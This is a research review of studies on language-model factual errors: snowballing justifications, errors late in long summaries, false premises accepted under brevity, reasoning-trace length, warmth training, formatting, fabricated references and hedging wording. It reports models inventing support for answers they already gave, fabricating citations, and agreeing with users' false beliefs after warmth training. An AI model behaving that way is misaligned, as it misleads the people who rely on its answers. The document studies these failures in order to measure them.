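An older paper, *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023), gives errors a much larger role in causing further errors. It tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions. The questions were whether a number was prime, whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college, and whether a list of flights connected two cities.

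GPT-4 began 96% of its answers with "Yes" or "No", and ChatGPT began 98% that way. These questions take several steps to work out, but a model can do very little computation before its first word. It then continues with an explanation that fits that word. For example, GPT-4 said that 9677 is not prime because 13 × 745 = 9677. The number is prime, and 13 × 745 is 9685.

Zhang and colleagues then asked each model about its false claims separately, in a new session. ChatGPT identified 67% of its own false claims as incorrect, and GPT-4 identified 87%. GPT-4, for example, correctly answered that 13 does not divide 9677. So these errors came from supporting an answer the model had already given, not from missing knowledge.

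ChatGPT answered 40% of the questions correctly and GPT-4 answered 17%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Every question in a set had the same correct answer, so a model that tended to give the other answer would score badly on the whole set. These scores are therefore weak evidence about accuracy on yes-or-no questions in general. The finding that the models could recognise their own false claims doesn't depend on this tendency.

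The two accounts are compatible because they concern different tasks. An explanation has to agree with the verdict before it, whereas the facts in a biography can mostly be true or false independently. Snowballing is therefore a bigger risk in arguments, diagnoses and proofs than in descriptions. Writing more can also reduce snowballing. When the prompt added "Let's think step by step", the models wrote out their reasoning before answering, and their error rates fell to zero on questions about senators, 10% or less on prime numbers and 30% or less on flights.

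Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, report what looks like snowballing in factual answers too. They wrote five factual questions on each of 600 topics and put them to 16 small open models, both one at a time and all five in one request. Almost every model was more accurate when it answered the questions one at a time. Within the combined answers, accuracy fell from 51.3% on the first question to 30.1% on the fifth. The next answer was right 24% of the time after three wrong answers in a row, and 57% of the time after four right ones.

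Differences in topic difficulty can explain those runs without snowballing. Half the topics came from Wikipedia's most-viewed pages and half from its least-viewed. Suppose a model gets 60% of questions right on the popular topics and 20% on the obscure ones, and no answer affects the next. After three wrong answers in a row, the topic is probably obscure, and the next answer has a 24% chance of being right. After four right answers in a row, the chance is about 60%. Both numbers are almost exactly the reported figures.

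The drop in accuracy from the first fact to the fifth is harder to explain away, but the order of the questions could contribute to it. A language model drafted the questions from Wikipedia articles, and it may have put the best-known facts first. A tester could check this by having the tested model answer each question alone and seeing whether accuracy still falls from the first to the fifth.

### Errors at the end of long summaries

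A model writing a summary, unlike one writing a biography, is given the facts. In *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025) had four models summarise documents of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. The long summaries were up to 30% of the document's length. The team split each summary into five equal parts and scored, from 0 to 1, how well the document supported the claims in each part.

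For Llama-3.1-8B on Wikipedia articles of 8,000 tokens, the scores from first part to last were 0.76, 0.70, 0.72, 0.69 and 0.61. The last part scored below the average of the other four at every document length, by 0.03 to 0.12. The same model showed a similar pattern on scientific papers and government reports. Mistral-7B was the exception, with its last part scoring above the average of the other four at four document lengths, level with it at two and below it at two.

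Yang and colleagues considered whether summaries naturally end on weaker material. In news summaries written by people, the scores dipped in the middle and then recovered, while the scores for Llama's summaries kept falling until the end. They suspect that Llama increasingly attends to its own summary instead of the document. A measure of the model's attention supports this. It was nearly four times as high for the last sentence of Llama's summaries as for the first or middle one, but roughly even across Mistral's. This is only weak evidence because it comes from two models.

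The scoring method may also exaggerate the drop. It compares each claim with one piece of the document at a time and keeps the best match, so a closing sentence that combines several passages could score low even if it is accurate.

This doesn't necessarily conflict with the biographies, where the position of the career section made no difference, because that section started a new topic and the end of a summary usually doesn't. Another of Yang and colleagues' results fits the idea that the effect of length depends on how much source material is available. Llama's long summaries scored 83.3% overall for faithfulness on 1,000-token documents and 86.8% on 8,000-token documents, with no downward trend in between, even though the summaries of the 8,000-token documents were several times longer. Someone checking a long summary should still start with its final part.

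### When brevity makes answers worse

A short answer can be less accurate if the question contains a falsehood. Giskard, a company that sells testing for AI systems, measures this in a set of tests called Phare. In Giskard's report *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers*, Dora (2025) says that telling models to be concise lowered their resistance to such questions by up to 20 points.

For *Phare*, Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025) took questions from satirical news sites and joke posts in English, French and Spanish and asked them as if they were serious. One question was which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions if the Rassemblement National won the elections. A model answered Italy and described a confidential plan called "Colère". Of the 876 test prompts, 446 included an instruction to be brief, such as to answer "in a few words", and 430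 did not.

Of the 17 models, 11, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick, did significantly worse when told to be brief. The other six, including Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, showed no clear change. Giskard has a commercial interest in finding failures, but it published its prompts, code and a set of questions, so others can repeat the test. Google DeepMind, the European Union and the French public bank Bpifrance helped fund the work.

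Dora argues that a good correction takes more than a few words, because the model has to reject the premise, explain the mistake and supply the truth. This is probably only part of the reason, because the graders also passed any answer that said the model knew of no such event, and "I'm not aware of any such plan" is hardly longer than a made-up answer. An instruction to answer in a few words may also push the model to supply the name or number the question asks for, much as a yes-or-no question pushes it to start with a verdict. Telling models to be brief but to point out any false premise would help separate the two explanations.

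GPT-4o, which appears in both sets of results, made fewer errors per claim in short biographies but accepted more false premises when told to be brief. This is because a short biography leaves out obscure details, while a short answer to a loaded question leaves out the correction. The two sets of answers also barely overlap in length, and even the shortest biographies, at about 100 words, had enough room for a correction. Anyone who plans to shorten a model's answers should include questions with false premises in the test set, and try both a limit of about 100 words and a much tighter one.

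### When reasoning text raises accuracy

Many models write out their reasoning before the visible answer, and this reasoning trace can run to thousands of words. Its effect on accuracy depends on whether the model can work out the answer by reasoning.

In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) tested two sizes of Qwen3, an open model that can answer with or without a reasoning trace. Althoubi collected eight answers to every problem in three sets of mathematics problems and two multiple-choice tests. On average, the model got fewer than half of its eight answers right on 37% of problems without reasoning and on 14% with reasoning. Because the same model gave both kinds of answer, differences in training can't explain this result.

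With reasoning on, two wrong answers to the same problem matched more often in all ten comparisons. For the larger model on MATH-500, a standard set of mathematics problems, the match rate rose from 30% to 49%. Checking whether repeated answers agree is therefore likely to miss a larger share of the mistakes a reasoning model still makes.

Reasoning helps much less with facts the model has to recall. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, tested 14 reasoning models on three sets of factual questions, without a search tool, and increased the amount of reasoning. Accuracy mostly stayed flat. OpenAI's o4-mini produced more than eight times as much reasoning with almost no change in accuracy. On SimpleQA, the share of questions answered wrongly rose by 9 percentage points for GPT-5, more than 15 for GPT-5 mini and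 25 for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b.

Most of that rise came from the models answering more questions. For gpt-oss-20b, 95% of the new wrong answers on SimpleQA were to questions it had declined when it reasoned less. Two models, Grok-3 mini and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, gave fewer wrong answers with more reasoning, mainly because they declined more often. Longer reasoning therefore seems to make little difference in a test that counts refusals as errors, but can look harmful in one that counts only wrong answers.

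The traces suggest how a refusal turns into a wrong answer. In one, gpt-oss-20b first wrote that a researcher had "maybe" received an honour in 2005, then invented supporting details and stated the wrong year fairly confidently. Zhao, Hooi and Ng liken this to confirmation bias. They also found that the wrong answer first appeared 46% of the way through short traces and only 17% of the way through long ones. But the long traces had more than eight times as many tokens, so the wrong answer appeared after about three times as many tokens as in the short ones, which weakens this evidence.

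They offer a theoretical reason for the flat accuracy. A model can derive the answer to a mathematics problem from the question, but it can't derive a stranger's birthday if it hasn't stored the date. Reasoning can still help a model retrieve a stored fact or combine several facts, so turning it on may raise accuracy even where extending it doesn't. Gemini 2.5, for example, gained more than 6 points on SimpleQA as its reasoning limit rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, and then stopped improving.

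*Phare LLM benchmark V2* (Berenstein, 2025) reports that reasoning models were better at rejecting false claims when users stated them outright, but had no measurable advantage when the falsehood was built into a question.

The benefit of reasoning may also shrink as models improve. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), from the data-curation company DatologyAI, compared small models that answer questions about images. Wordiness without reasoning didn't raise accuracy on any of eight groups of abilities. A model that wrote out its reasoning beat DatologyAI's concise model on four of the eight groups at 2 billion parameters, but on only one at 4 billion. The models had different training, though, and DatologyAI built the concise ones, so this is weaker evidence than a test that switches reasoning on and off in a single model.

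### Whether a long reasoning trace signals an error

A long trace often goes with a wrong answer. In Althoubi's tests, length predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.97 on open-ended mathematics and 0.52 to 0.80 on multiple-choice questions. An earlier study by Devic and colleagues found 0.62 to 0.79 for reasoning models and 0.56 to 0.60 for models without reasoning training, and attributed the difference to that training. Althoubi disagrees, because on MATH-500 models with and without reasoning had nearly the same average AUROC, 0.87 and 0.88, and Gemma-3-27B, which has had no reasoning training, scored highest. Althoubi thinks question format matters more, because response length varies widely on open-ended mathematics and much less on multiple choice.

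These figures pool easy and hard problems, so difficulty could again create much of the link. Two other studies control for difficulty by comparing answers to the same problem, and both still find that wrong answers are longer. *ShorterBetter* (2025) took ten answers to each of 150 mathematics problems from two small models and kept the problems with both right and wrong answers. The wrong answers were longer by about 5,500 tokens for one model and 5,900 for the other. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) found that wrong answers were also longer for ten reasoning models in mathematics and science.

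The contents of the traces suggest that the model writes more because its attempts at a solution are failing. In *Know When to Stop* (2026), phrases that mark an abandoned approach, such as "let me try another way", were more than four times as common in wrong traces as in right ones. Even among traces of similar length, the wrong ones had more repeated calculations and contradictions. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* reports that the share of steps on failed branches predicts errors better than length does.

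According to *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), most reasoning failures start early, and the model then writes a long run of plausible steps that follow from the mistake. This resembles snowballing, except that the first mistake is in the reasoning rather than in the first word of the answer.

A long reasoning trace predicts error more strongly in some models than in others. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) divides each model's MATH-500 traces into ten groups by length. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy peaked at 93% in the third and fourth groups and fell to 44% in the longest. QwQ-32B's accuracy fell by only about 27 points, and Qwen3's stayed almost flat. QwQ-32B and Qwen3 routinely write long traces, so an unusually long one is a weaker sign of error. DeepSeek-R1's results match a pattern described in the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large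 Reasoning Models* (2026), in which accuracy first improves with reasoning length and then declines.

On some tasks the link reverses. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025) reports that most models did slightly better when they reasoned for longer, although all the correlations were weak. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.50 in the shortest quarter of its reasoning traces and 0.58 in the longest.

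Even where wrong traces are clearly longer on average, length does not reliably predict whether a single answer is wrong. In *U-Space* (2026), the median wrong trace was 1.3 to 4.8 times as long as the median right one on four benchmarks, but the lengths of right and wrong traces overlapped heavily. A length cut-off also has to be set separately for each use. When Althoubi moved from MATH-500 to the other four tests, the AUROC of length fell by 0.08 to 0.22 in all eight models. Testers should also record how many traces hit the token limit, because a trace that stops before reaching an answer is both long and wrong.

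This evidence doesn't show that cutting a trace short would correct the answer. If the model is still searching for a solution, stopping it early only makes it answer sooner. Gemini 2.5 lost accuracy under tight limits because it often couldn't finish its reasoning. Forcing a model to continue isn't a reliable fix either, as the recall questions showed.

### Reasoning models and long factual answers

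When the visible answer is long, reasoning models can also do worse than similar models that don't write reasoning traces. Chen and colleagues compared two such pairs on six sets of prompts that call for long factual answers. The share of unsupported claims was 10 percentage points higher for DeepSeek-R1 than for DeepSeek-V3, and 13 points higher for QwQ-32B than for Qwen-2.5-32B.

They suggest that training is responsible. Developers train reasoning models largely on mathematics and code, where a program can check the result, and this training does little to reward factual accuracy elsewhere. The comparison can't confirm this, because the models in each pair differ both in their training and in whether they write out their reasoning. If the reasoning models also made more claims per answer, they may have run out of well-known facts, which could account for part of the gap.

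Reasoning text doesn't have to make answers less accurate. When Chen and colleagues rewarded a model for factual accuracy while training it to reason, its share of unsupported claims fell by an average of 23.1 percentage points and its answers became more detailed. A tester could check whether reasoning text itself causes errors by switching reasoning on and off in a model like Qwen3 and comparing long answers with similar numbers of claims.

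## How to test whether layout, citations and warm tone go with error

Making an answer longer requires adding claims or making them vaguer. Headings and a friendly tone can be added without changing the claims, but a model told to produce them may change its claims anyway. Testers therefore have to distinguish experiments that add these features to fixed claims from experiments that prompt a model to produce them.

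In a rewriting test, the tester changes the style of a finished answer but not its claims. The answer's accuracy stays the same, so only people's or graders' judgments of it can change. In a generation test, the tester has a model write in a certain style from the start. This can change the claims too, so only a generation test can show that a style leads to errors.

The University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* reports two answers to the question of whether Hitler escaped from Berlin to Argentina in 1945. An ordinary model answered that he took his own life in his bunker on 30 April. A copy that researchers had trained to sound warmer answered that many people believe he escaped, and that declassified US documents support the idea. An editor could have made the ordinary model's answer just as friendly without changing its account of Hitler's death.

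### How to run a generation test

1. Define the style by features that are visible in the text. The labelling instructions in *ReFormBench* (2026), a benchmark on correcting the format of answers, tell the labeller to ignore the question, record only features that are present and quote the answer as evidence for each.
2. Put the same questions to the same model in the style under test, in an opposite style and in a neutral one. If a prompt produces the style, make the other prompts equally long and detailed.
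3. If training produces the style, start from one set of conversations, have the same model rewrite the replies into each style, and keep the training settings identical. Check a sample to make sure the rewriting kept the facts.
4. Ask for the same length in every style, and count claims as well as words. If the lengths still differ, report the results with and without an adjustment for length, because the adjustment also removes any real effect that works through length.
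5. Grade the facts separately from the style. For example, *ListQA* (2026), a test of factual questions with lists as answers, searches the output for each item in the reference answer whether or not the model wrote a proper list. It scores the list format separately.
6. Compare the styles question by question, and report refusals separately.

Suppose that on 500 questions a warm style turns 60 right answers wrong and 35 wrong answers right, so the error rate rises by 5 percentage points. McNemar's test uses only the questions whose result changed:

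(60 − 35)² / (60 + 35) = 6.6

A value this high would come up only about 1% of the time if the style made no difference. The 60 new errors alone would be misleading, because many models change some of their answers even when given the same prompt twice.

### Training models to sound warmer

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) used most of these controls in an experiment published in *Nature* as *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They told GPT-4o to rewrite 3,667 ChatGPT replies in a warmer style without changing the meaning or facts. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-Small, Qwen-2.5-32B, Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o.

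The original and warm versions answered the same questions, and GPT-4o graded the answers. The team left out refusals, except on the disinformation prompts, where a refusal counted as correct. The warm versions' error rates were 8.6 percentage points higher on medical questions (MedQA), 8.4 higher on common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), 5.4 higher on disinformation and 4.9 higher on trivia (TriviaQA). Models trained on the rewritten text got more facts wrong even though the rewriting was meant to preserve every fact.

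They also added personal remarks to the questions, such as a sentence about feeling sad, or a false belief ("I think the answer is London" after a question about the capital of France). The table gives the average gap between the warm and original versions.

| What the user added | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
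| Any emotion (sadness, anger or happiness) | 8.9 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Anger and happiness by themselves didn't change the gap significantly, so sadness accounts for most of the effect of emotion. The overall rise is given as 10 to 30 points in the paper's abstract, but the averages in the table are all about 12 or lower. The higher figures apparently apply to particular models or conditions, and 7.4 points is the better estimate for a plain question.

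Length explains very little of the gap in error rates. The warm answers were shorter, averaging 734 characters compared with 877, and shorter answers were wrong slightly more often, but adjusting for length reduced the gap only from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

Most of the warm models also did about as well as the originals on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of broad knowledge, and on school mathematics, so they hadn't become less capable in general. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest, which lost 8.6 points on MMLU.

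The most useful control was a cold style. Ibrahim and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-32B, Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o on the same replies, rewritten to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than those of the original models. The cold models also had consistently lower error rates than the warm models, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of the conditions. If training on these conversations were harmful whatever the tone, the cold models should have become less accurate too.

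This control has two weaknesses. The cold version of GPT-4o had a lower learning rate than the warm one, so it may have changed less simply because its training was gentler. For the two open models, the warm and cold versions had identical settings. The cold replies were more concise as well as less friendly, and concision might affect accuracy by itself.

Asking for warmth in the prompt, without retraining, had smaller and less consistent effects. But when users stated a false belief, it lowered accuracy by up to 14 points for Qwen and up to 12 for Llama-3.1-70B.

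### Whether the tone or the training data is to blame

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, argue that much of the loss comes from the training data. Their paper responds to a 2025 preprint of the Oxford study. The training data consists of long conversations with ChatGPT, while the tests mostly use single factual questions. Training on such conversations could make a model worse at single questions, whatever the tone.

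To test this, they built a larger set of 15,870 conversations from the same source and used it to train three models of about 8 billion parameters each. They trained one version of each model on warm rewrites of the replies and another, which they call the no-tone control, on the original replies. The table averages their accuracy figures for TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and MedQA.

| Model | Before training | No-tone training | Warm training |
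|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66% | 62% | 60% |
| Qwen3-8B | 67% | 62% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B version) | 63% | 54% | 58% |

For Llama and Qwen3, training alone, without the warm rewriting, accounts for most of the accuracy loss. The DeepSeek model lost more accuracy without the rewriting than with it.

This seems to contradict the cold-style result, but the two groups trained their models differently. The smallest model in the cold control has 32 billion parameters, four times as many as these models. Shi and colleagues also trained on about five times as many conversations, at twice the learning rate used for the Oxford study's open models. Small size and heavier training both make a model more likely to forget things in general, and the Oxford team's smallest model showed signs of this on MMLU. The no-tone control is also an imperfect match, because its replies are unedited while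 the warm ones were rewritten. A neutral rewrite by the same model would be a better comparison.

Shi and colleagues then trained the models on 4,803 examples closer to the test questions. When the replies in these examples were warm, average accuracy on the same three tests fell by only 0.6 points. Some examples came from MedQA's training questions, so this practice may have hidden some loss of accuracy on MedQA. But none came from TriviaQA or TruthfulQA, and accuracy on those tests hardly fell either. This is good evidence that a warm tone doesn't have to make a model less accurate on plain factual questions.

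The results are less reassuring on MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs when a prompt pressures it to state a falsehood. These warm models scored 9 to 23 points below the originals. Models trained to match their tone to the task did better than the warm ones in all three cases. But among models trained on the ChatGPT conversations, the warm ones scored higher than the no-tone ones, so the effect of warmth on this test is still unclear.

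Prompting for warmth also gave mixed results. The Oxford team's warmth prompt lowered GPT-4o-mini's TriviaQA score from 73% to 62% but raised Llama-3.1-8B's from 66% to 69%. Exact-match scoring on TriviaQA may have marked friendly paraphrases of correct answers as wrong. On MedQA, the same prompt lowered GPT-4o-mini's score by 2 points and Llama's by 12. With a prompt that reserved warmth for emotional topics and requested direct answers to factual questions, both models scored at or above their usual level on both tests.

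The reinforcement learning evidence is preliminary. In a single run, Shi and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5-7B mainly for empathy. Its TriviaQA score fell by 6 points, its TruthfulQA score didn't change and its MedQA score rose by 2. They had no comparison run with a neutral reward, the same gap they criticise in earlier work.

The evidence for the Oxford finding is therefore strongest for the larger models, where warm training raised errors and cold training on the same conversations mostly didn't. The reply includes no retraining of models that large. For models of around 8 billion parameters, the training itself, rather than the warm tone, explains most of the loss in accuracy.

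Both studies compare versions of a model, so neither shows whether a single chatbot's warmer answers are more likely to be wrong. To find out, a tester could sample many answers to each question, score them for warmth, and calculate the AUROC of warmth as a predictor of error within each question.

### Reference lists and scholarly prose

References can make an answer look well researched even when they are wrong. Tiller, Marcon and colleagues checked this in *Generative artificial intelligence-driven chatbots and medical misinformation* (*BMJ Open*, 2026). In February 2025 they asked each of five chatbots (ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI and Grok) 50 health questions. They rated half of the answers problematic, meaning that someone who followed them without professional advice could plausibly be harmed or choose an ineffective treatment.

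The researchers also asked for ten scientific references at a time. Daily Sabah's *Popular AI chatbots often give problematic health advice* reports that the chatbots supplied about 81% of the references requested, but the median completeness score was 40%, and the middle half of the scores ranged from 20% to 67%. No chatbot produced a fully accurate list. According to ScienceAlert, the errors included wrong authors, broken links and papers that don't exist.

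A reference list can look nearly complete when much of the information in it is missing or wrong. The medical advice above it may still be correct. The researchers wrote the questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation, according to the BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, so the share of problematic answers is probably higher than in ordinary use.

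Newer models still invent references. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* reports that the share of fabricated references ranged from 18% to 50% for ChatGPT-5.2 and from 10% to 58% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no specific references for 70% of the questions. Testers should report missing references separately, as they do refusals, because a model that rarely cites anything could otherwise look very reliable or very poor, depending on how missing references are scored.

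To test whether citations predict error, a tester could ask the same questions with and without a request for references, then score the claims in the text separately from the references. This would show whether having to cite sources changes what the model claims. The tester could also check whether answers with more invented papers contain more false claims. If they do, failing to find the cited papers in a quick search would be a useful warning about the rest of the answer.

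Difficult, academic-sounding prose can also make an answer seem authoritative. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* examined 44 answers about wrist injuries, 11 from each of four chatbots. Four answers from Copilot and four from Gemini 3.5 Flash contained an inaccurate or misleading statement, while none from ChatGPT 5.5 or Perplexity did. On one standard measure of readability, Copilot and Gemini wrote at about an eleventh-grade level, and the other two wrote at an eighth- or ninth-grade level.

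As with length, other differences between the chatbots could explain this pattern. With only 11 answers from each chatbot, there are too few to compare its right answers with its wrong ones.

### Headings, lists and imposed formats

There is little direct evidence on whether headings and bullet points go with error. In the health audit, 32% of answers to open-ended questions, which typically called for a list, were highly problematic, compared with 7% for closed questions. But open-ended questions also leave more room for mistakes, so the list format may not have contributed to the difference.

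Comparisons between models can mislead in the opposite direction. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analysed a French website where users choose between answers from two models. Models that used more bold type, lists and headers tended to have higher ratings (correlation 0.60). Users may like formatting, or stronger models may organise their answers better. If the second explanation is true, layout would be as misleading here as length was in the legal research test.

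The closest tests of generation require models to answer reasoning problems in a set format. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) compared free-form answers with answers in JSON, XML, LaTeX and Markdown. JSON and XML are used to pass data between programs, and LaTeX is used to typeset documents. Markdown is the most relevant here because it is a common way to mark headings, bullet points and bold type.

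Across six open models and three tests of science, mathematics and logic, asking for Markdown lowered accuracy by an average of 2.9 points. Asking for other formats lowered it by 4.2 to 5.1 points. On the science questions, the nearest to factual recall, Markdown reduced accuracy by 1.9 points. Three newer closed models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano) lost less than 2 points with Markdown on every test, and sometimes gained. These averages exclude runs in which software forced the output to follow the format.

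Most of the loss disappeared when the open models answered freely and then put the answer into the required format in a second step. That second step resembles a rewriting test, because the answer is already fixed. The loss seems to come from solving a problem and formatting the solution at the same time. Lee and colleagues also removed the LaTeX markup from essays before grading them, to check whether the markup alone had lowered the scores. The scores barely changed, so the writing itself had become worse.

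*Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) shows why the instructions need to match across formats. A typical request for JSON is much longer than "think step by step", and its length could affect the answer. Fan therefore added a detailed prompt that asked for the same steps as the JSON prompt but let the model reply in ordinary prose. On hard mathematics problems, GPT-4o-mini scored 62% with the short prompt, 54% with the detailed prose prompt and 34% with JSON. The longer instructions caused about 9 of the 28 points lost, and the format caused about 19. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% with all three prompts.

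Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 36 points under Fan's JSON prompt but none in Lee and colleagues' mathematics test. Fan attributes much of the drop to answers that hit the token limit before they were finished, so the layout doesn't account for all of it.

On questions about law, physics and philosophy, Fan's JSON prompt lowered GPT-4o's score by about 11 points and GPT-4o-mini's by 19, while the two newer Claude models gained slightly. Fan also cites Yuan and colleagues, who found no causal effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios. Current models may therefore lose little accuracy from a simple layout, but these tests score one final answer per question, not the dozens of claims in a long, well-organised text.

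A more direct test would be to ask one model for 300-word biographies in plain prose, in bullet points and under headings, then compare factual precision and the number of claims. Headings could affect accuracy because one such as "Personal life" commits the model to a topic on which it may have little information. GPT-4o's biographies became less accurate when it had to write more about a narrow topic, so fixed headings might reduce accuracy more than headings the model chooses. The test should include both kinds.

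## How to test whether confident wording tracks accuracy

Words like "probably" and "certainly" indicate how likely a claim is to be true, which a heading does not. A tester can therefore check how often claims worded each way are right. If both kinds are equally accurate, the choice of word gives the reader no information about whether a claim is true.

### The procedure

1. Note whether the model hedges on its own or because the prompt tells it to. Unprompted hedges are the ones ordinary readers see, but they may be too rare to analyse.
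2. Extract the hedge or certainty phrase attached to each claim. In a long answer, "I think" in one sentence doesn't cover the next.
3. Group the claims by phrase, with unhedged claims as a separate group, and compute each group's accuracy. Set aside rare phrases. If a phrase's true accuracy is 70%, a figure based on 10 uses will typically be off by about 15 points, and one based on 100 uses by about 5.
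4. Repeat this on other subjects with the same model and prompt. Check whether each phrase keeps its accuracy and whether the phrases keep their order, both with and without the unhedged group.

Suppose a model answers questions on two subjects, with these results:

| Wording | Right on geography | Right on medicine |
|---|---|---|
| No hedge | 92% | 70% |
| "I'm fairly sure" | 88% | 60% |
| "Probably" | 80% | 55% |
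| "I think" | 72% | 64% |

A reader who learns from the geography answers that "probably" means 80% accuracy will overestimate the accuracy of "probably" answers on medicine by 25 percentage points. Averaging the two subjects gives 67.5%, which is off by 12.5 points on each. The ranking of the wordings also changes between subjects, since "I think" is the least accurate wording on geography but is more accurate than the other two hedges on medicine.

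Step 4 is to report the order with and without the unhedged group because including that group can hide this problem. The rank correlation between the two subjects is 0.4 for all four rows, but −0.5 for the three phrases alone.

The results also depend on what counts as a hedge. *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026), a paper on training models to reason towards explanations, has a useful list that includes "might", "I suspect" and "it is unclear", but also "typically" and "roughly", which often belong to the claim itself. For example, a model can be certain that cats typically weigh about four kilograms. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, coded answers as hedged, qualified or assertive, and put "likely" in the same middle category as a plain statement. Their two raters agreed only moderately at first (kappa of 0.50), but agreed completely after rereading the definitions and scoring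 the answers again. A tester should therefore publish the word list with the results.

### Internal certainty, wording and accuracy

A model's internal certainty is how strongly it favours its answer over the alternatives. This is separate from the certainty its words convey, and both are separate from whether the answer is right.

Researchers can estimate internal certainty from the probabilities the model gives to its words, though many commercial services don't reveal them, or from repeated answers, as semantic entropy does. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, draw K extra answers and score each sentence of the original as

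certainty = 1 − (number of extra answers that contradict the sentence) / K

If 2 of 20 extra answers contradict a sentence, its certainty is 0.9. Asking the model for a confidence score takes less compute, but the model also writes that score, so it may not reflect what happens inside the model.

Researchers measure how certain the wording is by having people rate how assertive a text sounds, or by training a model to predict those ratings. They measure accuracy by grading the answers.

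Wording can fail to track accuracy for two reasons. If a model flatly states the same wrong date in all 20 samples, its wording matches its certainty, but the certainty is misplaced. If it flatly states a different date each time, its wording doesn't reflect its uncertainty. Better hedging could fix the second problem but not the first.

If wording is related to accuracy only through internal certainty, the correlation between wording and accuracy is the correlation between wording and certainty multiplied by the correlation between certainty and accuracy. If those are 0.3 and 0.5, the result is only 0.15, which is weaker than either.

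In *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (2024), Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues made an early estimate of the link between wording and certainty. They asked GPT-4 to judge political statements that PolitiFact had already fact-checked, explain each verdict and give an uncertainty score. A version of GPT-4o trained on human ratings then scored how assertive the explanations sounded. In the sample used for a survey of 467 Americans, assertiveness correlated only 0.06 with internal certainty.

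That figure exaggerates the mismatch because the survey included versions of each explanation that GPT-4o had rewritten to be more or less assertive. The rewrites changed the wording but not GPT-4's certainty about the verdict. Among explanations of medium assertiveness, which included the originals, the correlation was 0.14. In the main comparison, which had no such rewrites, it was 0.3. This is still weak, but it is a fairer estimate of how closely GPT-4's own wording matched its certainty.

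### Whether a phrase keeps its meaning on other subjects

Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, tested the link between wording and accuracy directly. They prompted seven models to express their confidence in words on seven datasets, which included school mathematics, medicine and law. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. For each phrase, the team computed

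phrase accuracy = right answers containing the phrase / all answers containing the phrase

They then used the phrase accuracies from one set of questions to predict accuracy on new questions, from either the same dataset or a different one. The table shows the average gap between predicted and actual accuracy, in percentage points, for both phrases and confidence stated as a number. The last column shows how consistent the order of the phrases was across datasets, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation.

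| Model | Same dataset | Other datasets | Stated number | Order of phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.6 | 11.8 | 7.6 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 4.8 | 10.4 | 8.9 | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.1 | 16.0 | 22.7 | 0.11 |
| Mistral-7B | 10.6 | 24.8 | 24.5 | 0.11 |
| Average of all seven | 8.2 | 17.7 | 16.6 | 0.21 |

Small gaps between predicted and actual accuracy within a dataset don't show that the phrases are informative. If answers were 70% accurate whichever phrase they used, the predictions would be almost perfect, yet no phrase would help a reader tell right answers from wrong ones. A better test is whether the phrases rank in the same order of accuracy across datasets, and their order was only weakly consistent. Rare phrases don't explain this, because the average correlation was still 0.21 when Liu and colleagues kept only phrases with at least 100 uses.

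The accuracy of answers containing a given phrase mostly depended on the model's accuracy on the whole dataset, with an average correlation of 0.76. "Probably" therefore means something different on hard questions than on easy ones, as in the made-up example. More accurate models kept the order somewhat better, but even the best of the seven reached only 0.37.

In May 2026, Liu and Cohan asked whether a model consistently uses phrases such as "perhaps" at the same level of internal certainty, even if it uses them differently from people. They tested 13 models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and several sizes of Qwen3 and Llama, on 11 datasets. They prompted each model to answer succinctly and to use at most one hedge per sentence when unsure.

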